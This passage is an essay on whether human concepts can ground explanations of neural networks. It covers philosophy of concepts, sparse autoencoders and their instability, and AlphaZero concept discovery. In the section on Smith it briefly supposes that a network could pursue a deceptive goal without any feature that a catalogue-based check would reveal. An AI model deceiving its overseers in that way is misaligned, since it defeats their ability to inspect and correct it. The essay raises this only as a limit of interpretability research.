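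The remaining account compares concepts to small scientific theories. Someone who has the concept of flu knows that it involves a virus and a runny nose, and that the virus causes the runny nose. The account explains the judgement about the dog, because people assume that something hidden makes an animal a dog whatever it looks like. But it also makes a concept depend on many of a person's other beliefs. Since no two people share all their beliefs, it is hard to say when they share a concept. This is a problem for explanations, which have to use concepts that author and reader share.

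### Machery's case against "concept"

In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery (2010) concludes that psychologists should stop looking for the correct theory of concepts. He defines a concept of dogs as the information about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most higher mental tasks, such as sorting, inference and understanding language. He argues that people usually have several such bodies of information about the same thing, typically a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory.

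These might instead be three parts of a single concept, so Machery gives two criteria for counting concepts. Two pieces of information belong to different concepts if retrieving one does not help a person to retrieve the other, or if they lead to conflicting judgements and the person regards neither as overruling the other. Most people expect grandmothers to have grey hair, but they give up this expectation when they meet a young-looking woman whose child is a parent. The expectation and the definition can therefore belong to one concept of "grandmother". By contrast, when Machery and a co-author asked people about sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit", between 20% and 80% of participants accepted both, depending on the pair of sentences. Machery's preferred explanation, which he admits isn't the only possible one, is that people consult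 a theory when they accept the first sentence and a prototype when they accept the second.

He adds that in experiments on sorting and inference, some results fit prototypes best, some fit exemplars and some fit theories. For example, tree experts who judged inferences about trees often reasoned from causes rather than from how typical a tree was. If the three have little in common that science could discover, "concept" does not refer to a natural kind, a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some common cause. In that case, Machery thinks, psychologists should drop the word and talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead, unless keeping it clearly does more good than harm.

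Many philosophers and psychologists disagree. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Doing Without Concepts*, the book behind Machery's article, finds that his evidence falls far short of supporting so drastic a conclusion. *Theoretical indispensability of concepts* (2020) defends the older view that concepts are constituents of thoughts. Machery objects that nobody understands "constituent" well, but the paper points out that he mentions a theory that gives the word a fairly clear sense. Shea uses "concept" for the mental representation with which a person thinks about birds, say, and "conception" for the information it gives access to. On this usage, the experiments show that people have varied conceptions, but the concept can still be one thing.

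This dispute among psychologists doesn't settle whether a definition of explanation that uses the word "concept" is empty. They disagree about what goes on in a person's head, whereas a concept in a concept set is a property of inputs, and the concept map only needs a value for each input. It makes no difference to the map whether a radiologist recognises bone spurs by a prototype or by remembering last week's patients, as long as it is clear which x-rays show them. So neither the objection nor a reply to it depends on an agreed theory of concepts.

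Machery's findings also raise a more practical problem. Suppose a model decides which products go on a shop's fruit shelf, and its decision about tomatoes is explained as "fruit: present". A reader may think of fruit as a botanist does or as a cook does, and may switch between the two within a minute, so the explanation has to specify which sense it uses. Differences between people are a larger problem. In the studies Machery reviews, people's ratings of how typical various things are of a category correlated at about 0.5 between individuals and about 0.8 when one person repeated the task. One person's ratings therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in another's, and almost two thirds of the variation in her own later ratings. Because these figures concern typicality, they matter most for concepts that come in degrees. Machery doubts that psychology needs a criterion for when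 two people have the same concept. Concept-based explanation does need one, because the person who labels the pictures is seldom the person who reads the explanation, but it would be enough for the two to agree about the inputs in question.

### Circle, regress or arbitrary choice

The step about tests contains three objections that need different answers. One is that a definition based on understanding is circular. Suppose a user understands a model if she understands each concept in the explanation and can follow how they combine. The word "understands" appears twice, but it applies first to a whole model and then to a single concept. Mathematicians do something similar when they define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1. That definition works because the factorial of 1 is given separately, so the chain ends.

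The account is circular only if understanding a property also consists in having an explanation of it. We could explain "bone spur" as a bony projection along the edge of a joint, but the reader would then need explanations of "projection" and "joint", and so on in a regress. The philosopher Michael Dummett used an argument of this kind against the idea that people understand words by translating them into mental symbols. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, one can understand a second language by translating it into one's first, but if understanding the first language also required translation, something would have to explain how we understand the language of the mind. Dummett and others therefore identify concepts with abilities. Having the concept "cat" might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them.

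Critics reply that abilities cannot explain how people form an unlimited number of new thoughts, and that the best account of an ability may itself refer to mental representations. They may be right about the nature of concepts, but to stop the regress we only need abilities as evidence that somebody has a concept. An examiner can establish that a pupil can multiply without a theory of what happens in the pupil's head.

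The remaining charge against a fixed list is that it is arbitrary. This charge is the hardest to dismiss, and variation in people's concepts supports it. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, reports that the distinction between cutting and breaking, which seems obvious to English speakers, is not universal, although there is evidence that people in different cultures organise their concepts of walking, running and similar movements along the same dimensions. Shea also warns that most data on concepts come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A list of "human" concepts is therefore likely to be a list of some people's concepts. There can still be good reasons for such a list. A list of ten signs of arthritis is arbitrary as a list of human concepts, but a radiologist can justify each entry.

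### Testing concepts one at a time

If understanding a single concept is an ability, we can test it. An examiner can show the user twenty new photographs, half of them striped, and ask her to sort them. Someone guessing would get at least eighteen right about once in 5,000 tries. The examiner can then ask her to name what the striped photographs have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues used tasks of both kinds, and people did much better at picking out the odd image than at agreeing on a name. Neither task involves the notion of explanation or interpretability. On this view, the definition does move the difficulty, but it also reduces it, by replacing the vague question of whether the user understands a network with a set of small questions that have measurable answers, plus one about how the concepts combine.

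Having a concept takes more than sorting and naming. Shea mentions a person who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles. His word still refers to the disease of the joints, and he might learn to sort x-rays of knees well. But if an explanation mentioned arthritis, he would draw the wrong conclusions from it. A proper test would therefore include questions about what follows when the concept is present.

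A user who passes the test for every concept may still misunderstand the concepts in combination. If she applies each of ten concepts correctly 95% of the time and her errors are independent, she gets all ten right for only about 60% of inputs. A combination can also mislead her when she applies each concept correctly. People think of a typical pet as something like a dog or a cat, a typical fish as something like a salmon, and a typical pet fish as something like a goldfish, which is not a typical pet or a typical fish. If a model's output depends on "pet" and "fish" both being present, a user who pictures a goldfish may not expect the same output for a large grey carp kept as a pet.

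Anyone who tests the individual concepts must therefore also test the whole explanation by asking the user to predict the model's output, as Mutahar and Miller did with trees and sums. Prediction is a better-defined goal than understanding, but some people will think it leaves something out, because a user can learn to predict an output from ten concepts without seeing why anyone would combine them that way. To that extent the objector is right that part of the original difficulty remains, although it now concerns the combining function more than the notion of a concept.

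### Concepts that the world favours

The charge that an impersonal test would admit contrived properties assumes that such properties are not human-level concepts, which isn't obviously true. "Chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday" is an example from the philosophical literature of a concept without a prototype, and everyone who knows English understands it. People also put together concepts for an occasion, such as "things to sell at a garage sale". A user who has the dates can easily apply "striped or photographed on a Tuesday", but she has no reason to. To exclude this property, we need a standard other than whether people can understand it.

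Some philosophers think that the world supplies a ranking of properties. David Lewis argued in the 1980s that only a small minority of properties are natural, meaning that things which share them really resemble each other. Mass and electric charge are the clearest cases. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in such basic terms. A definition of "striped or photographed on a Tuesday" would have to define both "striped" and the date, so the combined property is less natural than either part. The same ranking would also settle the choice between "green" and "grue".

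However, Lewis's ranking does not follow human familiarity. "Reflects at least 40% of light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres" has a short physical definition, but most people would have no use for it in an explanation. A physical definition of "bedroom" or "basketball jersey" would have to include many human customs and might be very long. Choosing a concept set by naturalness would therefore favour concepts that are easy to define in physical terms over those familiar to most people.

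In a 1969 essay on natural kinds, W. V. Quine tried to connect our concepts with the world's kinds. He argued that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection has presumably shaped it, because creatures that grouped things badly would have made bad predictions and left fewer descendants. This gives some reason to expect our concepts to match the world's kinds, but mainly for things that mattered to our ancestors' survival. Natural selection cannot have prepared us for recent inventions such as credit scores. Quine also observed that colour dominates our untrained sense of similarity but has little importance in physics.

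John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more recent version, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Consider a tank of gas. Nobody could track the individual molecules, but almost everything about them that affects distant objects is contained in a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth calls such a summary an abstraction. The hypothesis makes three claims:

- Most physical systems have summaries that are much smaller than a full description and contain the information relevant far away.
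- People's everyday concepts are such summaries.
- Many different kinds of minds and machines learn approximately the same ones.

The reply to the objection depends on the claim that people's everyday concepts are among the abstractions the world favours. Otherwise, the world could favour abstractions that no user understands. The claim is plausible for "tree", which summarises many cells and leaves, but much less so for "retro" or "creditworthy". Whether networks learn the same summaries as people is an empirical question for researchers who look for concepts inside the model.

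Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a complex system. They are writing about the parts of networks, and they criticise the hope, expressed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, of carving networks "at their joints". In the life sciences, some researchers study ecosystems and others study organisms, organs, cells or molecules. None of these levels is more real than the others, and which one matters most depends largely on what the researchers want to do.

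This pluralism is compatible with a modest use of naturalness. Biology has many good vocabularies, but none includes the concept "cell or photographed on a Tuesday". We may therefore be able to reject bad concepts as unnatural, even if naturalness doesn't determine which of the good ones to use. To choose among the good ones, Williams and colleagues would ask how well a way of dividing the system supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

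### Choosing concepts for a purpose

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would have accepted that choice as a practical one. His method, explication, replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one. In a passage from 1950 that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, Carnap admits that one cannot state the old concept in exact terms and asks only that informal explanations and examples make it as clear as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists his four criteria for the replacement:

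- It should be exact.
- It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve many of its uses.
- It should be fruitful, for instance by allowing people to state general laws.
- It should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Similarity can give way to the rest. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and biologists found it useful to exclude them.

One old concept can also have several replacements. Carnap noted that scientists who say evidence confirms a hypothesis may mean either that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before or that it makes the hypothesis highly probable. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of the disease is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. The result confirms the disease in the first sense, because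 the probability has risen from 1%, but not in the second. On Carnap's view, it is meaningless to ask which sense is correct, although one may suit a given purpose better.

If we treat the definition of explanation as an explication, it does fairly well. It is exact once someone has chosen the concepts, the operations, the inputs, the tolerance and the size. It has been fruitful, since it led to measurements of completeness and leakage that the everyday word would not have suggested. It needs more care on similarity. A sum whose only term is "the network answers zebra" is too unlike what people call an explanation, which gives us a reason to exclude it even without a theory of concepts. The choice of concepts is also no longer arbitrary, because it can be justified by the purpose of the explanation. A radiologist who corrects grades needs the clinical signs, while an engineer who suspects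 that the network recognises one hospital's scanner needs concepts for marks on the film.

P. F. Strawson objected that a philosopher who replaces a troublesome concept has changed the subject and left the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when people state them precisely. This reply is less convincing in Lucie's case. Her question about the mortgage may be vague, but it isn't confused, and a precise answer to a different question won't help her. Brun (2016) also describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, as distinct from changing them for other purposes, and Lucie's purpose is practical. Carnap's criteria can guide the researcher who defines "explanation", but Lucie also needs a concept set that suits someone trying to get a mortgage.

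The main drawback of this reply is that it makes explanations relative to a purpose. The bank may want to show that its model follows sound lending practice, and "payment history" and "income" are good concepts for that. Lucie may want to know what she could change before she applies again, and for that purpose "late payments in her early twenties" is accurate but useless. Both explanations could reproduce the model's output equally well. The statement "The bank has explained the decision" is therefore incomplete until someone adds for whom and for what purpose. A relative claim can still be false, because a list of concepts that fails to reproduce the output doesn't explain it to anyone. But whoever sets the purpose has much influence over the explanation, so the bank should not be the only one to set it.

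### Doing without a definition

Casper, in *EIS II*, an essay from a series on interpretability for engineers, questions whether we need to define interpretability at all. In an earlier draft, he defined an interpretability tool as any method that helps to predict or describe something novel about a system, but he then stopped caring about any particular definition. He argues that for an engineer, interpretability is a means to an end, and its tools are interchangeable with everything else that helps to describe, evaluate or repair a model. "This model handles 85% of the data correctly" can be as useful as a detailed account of neurons. He quotes a 2020 article by Krishnan, who warns that a focus on interpretability treats one possible solution as if it were the problem.

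Casper illustrates this with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015, users discovered that a Google image system often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a skilled researcher, studies the network's neurons and weights at length and forms a detailed hypothesis. Editing the network accordingly makes it label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people. He proposes adding more and retraining, which mostly solves the problem. Arguing about whether Alice's hypothesis used proper concepts would not have helped anyone.

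The parable is invented, so it shows that a simple method can beat a sophisticated one, but not how often this happens. It also takes for granted what counts as success. One reader commented that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. That solution is perfect if we count only insulting labels, but it fails on every picture of a gorilla if we also count correct labels. We cannot compare it with Bob's solution until we decide which errors matter and how much. Another reader pointed out that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars by every measure except their promise, so a standard of usefulness also needs a time period. Casper allows for this when he says that work like Alice's could still lead to useful insights later.

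Any such standard uses human concepts, since nobody can count mislabelled people without the concept of a person. But it demands much less than a concept-based explanation does. The concepts only have to describe the goal, and people only have to agree on how to apply them to the outputs. Nobody has to find them inside the network or combine them into a formula. This gives an engineer who wants to remove a fault a good reason to set the objection aside, but it gives Lucie a weaker one. If the bank retrained SmartCredit on better data, the new version might grant her the mortgage, but she still wouldn't know why the old one had refused it.

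## Taking the concepts from the model

To tell Lucie why SmartCredit refused her, the bank needs concepts that describe what happened inside that network. Most concept sets come from people, or from language models that learned their words from people. But if a trained network already contains its own concepts, perhaps nobody has to choose a set. Researchers would only have to find and list the network's concepts, and critics could no longer call the set arbitrary.

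The main tool for taking concepts from a model is the sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the hope behind it, which is that a complete list of a model's features might let people check, for example, that the model will never lie.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units make poor concepts because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) attributes this to superposition. A network can represent more properties than it has units by giving each property a direction that combines many units.

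A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions from the activations a of one layer. It works in two steps:

z = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = c + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

The encoder turns the activations into m feature values, the z's. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which can leave many features inactive at once. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each direction d by its feature's value and adding the results. The directions together are called a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on a 768-unit layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In the smallest dictionary, about 35 features were active on a typical input.

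Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λS(z).

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. S(z) penalises the use of many features at once, and is often the sum of the feature values. λ sets how much this penalty counts. Researchers fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every feature value and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations.

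Suppose the direction for "striped" is perpendicular to all the others, and a picture's activations have a component v along it. The best feature value z minimises (v − z)² + λz, so z is v − λ/2 if v is larger than λ/2, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.4, bold stripes with v = 1 get a value of 0.8, and faint stripes with v = 0.15 get 0. Whether the faint stripes count as stripes therefore depends on λ, which nothing in the network determines. A common variant of the autoencoder, called TopK, keeps only the k largest values and needs no penalty, but someone has to choose k.

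The method also rests on assumptions about what a feature is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and are rarely active. Anyone who uses TopK also assumes that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. They give two possible reasons for making such assumptions: the assumptions may fit the data, or they may lead to structures that people find easier to understand. If the second reason guides the choice, human understanding shapes the list of features before anyone examines them.

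### Giving the features names

A trained autoencoder returns numbered directions, called features, without names. To name a feature, a researcher reads the texts on which it is most active, looks for what they have in common, and may also check which words it makes the model more likely to produce. This is impractical for a person to do for tens of thousands of features, so language models usually do it instead.

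The usual test of a name is whether a reader, normally a language model, can use it to predict when the feature is active. Feldhus and Kopf report that when GPT-4 named all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 names scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Sparse autoencoders should improve on single neurons. Paulo and Belrose had a language model name about 32,800 sparse autoencoder features and then judge from each name which of 200 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did, so guessing would be right half the time. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the names scored above 0.8. Many of these names therefore describe part of what the feature responds to but miss much of it.

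Feldhus and Kopf add that the naming model often gives overly broad descriptions, and that changing the prompt or the naming model can change the name. They also say a high score may reflect the skill of the predicting model more than the quality of the name.

This procedure works poorly for a feature that is perfectly regular but has no name in any human language. Its description will be clumsy, so predictions based on that description will be poor, and the feature will score as low as one that responds to a jumble. The score measures how well a feature fits words people already have, so a low score could mean either that the feature represents a concept people lack or that it represents no concept.

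One could instead ask the model, and accept as concepts only the representations it can put into words. For a language model, this would identify representations connected to what it says, which could be useful to someone who wants to question it. But the model learned its words from human writing, so the test favors concepts that people share. According to Feldhus and Kopf, free-text explanations from language models are also more plausible than those from other methods but are not guaranteed to be faithful. To find out whether a reported concept influences the output, one still has to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

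A network also doesn't need words to represent a human concept. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and cannot produce a sentence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. This is some of the best evidence that networks can arrive at our concepts without copying them from us. However, the researchers used human concepts to look for matches, and a match shows that the information is present but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

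### Dictionaries of different sizes

If the concept set came from the network, the list of features should be unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). Leask and colleagues call this kind of list canonical, and they looked for evidence against such a list by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

Researchers already knew that a feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower features in a larger one. In one earlier study, the small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data in letters and digits, and the larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting alone would be fairly harmless, because a coarse description and a more detailed one can both be accurate.

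To test completeness, Leask and colleagues took features from a dictionary of 1,536 and added them one at a time to a dictionary of 768. If the smaller dictionary already covers a feature, adding it counts the same information twice and increases the error in the rebuilt activations. If the error falls, the smaller dictionary was missing something. Of the 1,536 features, 657 did not closely resemble any in the smaller dictionary, and adding these tended to reduce the error. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher than on other texts, while the larger dictionary's was 13% higher.

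A larger dictionary can contain different concepts, though, not just more detailed ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary of nine can have one for each coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present with a value of 1, the penalty for the first dictionary is 2λ. The second uses a single direction halfway between them with a value of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations exactly, so minimising the penalty favours the nine compounds even though the network represents six properties.

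To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It learned to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that responded to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given a description of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

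The pieces account for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so they don't fully describe "Einstein". They also come from the same kind of autoencoder, with its own dictionary size and limit on active features. The experiment shows that many features can be broken down further, but not that the pieces are atomic. The autoencoder split Android, the operating system, into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and the last of these is not obviously a useful basic concept.

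Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, did not test very large dictionaries, and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task, a choice they call subjective. As with "round" and "matched", which set is better depends on what one wants to explain.

### The same data with a different random start

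Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and Paulo and Belrose tested how much the features depend on them. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same texts in the same order. An algorithm then paired each feature of one with a feature of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

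Only 42% of the small model's features were shared between runs. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. With nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Even a feature with a readable name may not appear when an autoencoder is trained again. Shared features had better names on average, but some unshared ones also had very good names. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its name scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. An analyst who trained only the second autoencoder would probably not have known that this concept was available.

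How many features recur depends on the method. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Earlier researchers found that more than 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder that penalises the sum of the values. Paulo and Belrose confirm that the older type is more stable. This makes it a better choice when results need to be repeatable, but stability doesn't prove that the features are the network's own. With the coloured shapes, for example, every run could find the same nine compounds.

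A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes the disagreement between runs look less serious. It compared many models, layers and types of autoencoder, and found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They also tend to lie in the same small regions of activation space across runs, even though their individual directions differ.

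Four dimensions are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose one run finds four perpendicular directions. Another run finds these four, written in terms of the first ones:

- (1, 1, 1, 1)/2
- (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
- (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
- (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

The cosine similarity between any direction from one run and any direction from the other is 0.5 or −0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard the runs share no features. Yet both sets of directions span the same four-dimensional space, and each set can be computed from the other. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that much of the dependence on the random start comes from this kind of ambiguity rather than from noise. They also built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several runs.

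This helps someone who wants to compress activations more than someone who wants concepts, because people name directions, not four-dimensional spaces. The network determines the space, but the random start, or whoever pools the runs, determines which four properties an explanation will mention.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Even a dictionary that came out the same every time might leave out part of what a network does. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 against what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which says that a network computes only with directions, each with a single meaning that a person can understand. If this were true, a long enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. Smith accepts that networks represent many properties as directions, but he does not think this is good evidence that they represent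 everything that way.

One of his reasons is that some variables have meaning only inside a computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, whose value may correspond to nothing in the input or output. If a network contained such a variable, a researcher reading the texts that activated it would find no pattern, even though the variable would be simple to someone who knew the procedure it belongs to.

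Smith's main argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it anywhere. Suppose AlphaZero prefers one move to another because it has searched through thousands of continuations and the first move came out better on average. The network need not contain a direction that represents this reason. The preference results from the whole process, so an analyst who lists features will not find it. Likewise, an animal can behave as though its goal were to leave many descendants without representing that goal. A system could therefore act deceptively without having a feature for deception, in which case searching a catalogue of features would not reveal the deceptive goal.

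He also doubts that naming a feature explains much. Saying that a network has an Arabic feature only partly explains how it recognises Arabic, because the feature might respond to the letters of the alphabet or to grammar. And if a network understood Arabic by activating a feature, we could ask how the feature understands it. Dummett described the same regress for words and mental symbols, and here too it ends when we turn to what the network can do.

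These arguments establish what a network could contain, but they don't show that any particular network contains it. Smith works on sparse autoencoders himself and regards them as tools for exploration that can reveal important representations but cannot guarantee that none is missing.

Another researcher, Lucius Bushnaq, objects that even the features an autoencoder does find may not be the variables the network uses. He imagines a network that draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail, and its later layers use only these numbers to draw. An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find "giraffe" and "elephant", because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for fifty. With a larger dictionary it might find "fat giraffe". But the later layers don't use the concept "giraffe".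 Given fifty numbers that describe a unicorn, they would draw one, even if the network's training data contained no unicorns. In Bushnaq's view, a good algorithm summarises the world in a few variables that can all be active together, and a sparsity penalty selects against such variables.

The example is unusually unfavorable to sparse autoencoders because it has only one task. A language model handles many tasks, such as Latin grammar, computer code and opinion pieces, and any one text involves few of them. The autoencoder has to divide its dictionary among all of them, so it may not have room for a thousand features for individual animals and might keep furriness and size instead. The outcome depends on the size of the dictionary, which is again the analyst's choice.

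Bushnaq's worry also suggests that the features might reflect patterns in the data rather than anything the network has learned. In an informal test, researchers trained autoencoders on a small language model with random weights. Most of the features showed no obvious pattern, and the best ones responded only to single words. The features from the trained model looked much better, so training does contribute something. But when the researchers kept the trained first step, which turns words into vectors, and randomised the rest, some features responded to groups such as "make", "makes" and "making", so a sensible-looking feature is not by itself evidence of what the later layers have learned.

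Most concept sets will fail to rebuild the network's activations or predict its output, which rules them out. People choose among the rest when they set the penalty and the dictionary size, and when they decide which names are good enough.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Sparse autoencoders and human names work best where the network's concepts resemble ours. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains no irrelevant information, and they test whether it can be taught to somebody else. Unlike most definitions, theirs doesn't require a concept to have a name or a description.

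They represent each concept as a vector in AlphaZero's activations and search for it in four steps:

1. They collect positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. Concepts that matter here are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late.
2. For each position, they take the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers and several worse ones. They look for a vector v whose product with the activations is higher at every step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of the others. Among the vectors that qualify, they choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.
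3. They check whether a weaker player can learn the concept. The pupil is an early version of AlphaZero that chooses the final version's move in less than 20% of the concept's positions. It trains on some of these positions, and the researchers test it on others.
4. They check whether the concept is new to people, by comparing how well v can be rebuilt from directions typical of AlphaZero's games and from directions typical of grandmasters' games.

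Suppose the second step involves only two units. If the preferred continuation has activations (3, 1) and a worse one has (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). Requiring the product of v with this difference to be at least 1 gives v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second unit no weight. The minimum must be positive because v = (0, 0) would otherwise satisfy every condition. If the preferred continuation works by preventing something, the inequality reverses.

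The requirements for the pupil eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty check eliminated 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both. The early version of AlphaZero learned much more from a concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the lessons did not work merely because the teacher was stronger.

A concept counts as "new" in this comparison if it is poorly represented in the games grandmasters played, as encoded by AlphaZero's own network. Grandmasters may therefore already know a "new" concept but seldom have reason to use it.

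Four grandmasters then took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

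| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But if each concept counts as one observation, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. A cruder test uses only the ten concepts on which performance changed. If improvement and decline were equally likely, players would improve on at least eight of the ten about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, and Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

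The paper also mentions that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. The test on an early version of AlphaZero included a comparison with random positions that could reveal such an effect, but the test on the grandmasters did not. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have made the result much clearer, although few world champions are available to recruit.

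One puzzle shows what a player might have learned. The grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance exposed Black's king, and a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, this trade loses three points of material, and without the pawn advance White would have lost the game. After studying the concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

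Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but they admit that the description may not capture it and that what the puzzles have in common isn't obvious. Strong players already knew each part of the concept, but the combination and the positions in which AlphaZero applied it surprised them. The players may have learned to recognise these situations without anyone, including the researchers, being able to say what they had learned.

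### New words and lessons

An inaccurate description could do harm if people relied on it. A reader who sees "tactical threats for long-term gain" will think of familiar ideas and miss what is new. Schut and colleagues note that any description in ordinary language resembles existing concepts, because the words already have meanings, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued more generally for new words in their 2025 paper "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary".

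Fields of expertise often grow by adding new words. Chess players say "fork" for a move that attacks two pieces at once, and a beginner who learns the word starts to see forks. A new word for a concept from a network would let people refer to the concept, disagree about whether it applies and use it in longer explanations, without pretending that it means the same as a word they already have. "Texture 17" could become a useful term for radiologists who have studied enough examples, but it would mean nothing to everyone else. A new word also has to be general enough to reuse, because nobody could learn a separate word for each of a network's rare features.

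Ayonrinde thinks interpretability researchers have neglected teaching. His 2025 paper *Position*, which is not the 2026 paper of that name, treats interpretability as two-way communication between a model and a person. He argues that a good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person, and communicated effectively, but that current methods concentrate on faithfulness. He proposes two ways to use a model's representations to teach people new and useful concepts, called Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation. The grandmasters' lessons fit the idea of learning before an explanation, because the grandmasters had to acquire concepts before an explanation could use them.

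All this assumes that people can learn the concepts that matter, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a system that belongs to "some explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle allows people plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. It implies that alien concepts, which are important to a network's computation but which nobody could translate into human terms, are rare or don't exist.

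Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for the principle, but ask others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They also leave the complexity class undefined, which matters because the principle would be true by definition if the class contained only systems that people can understand.

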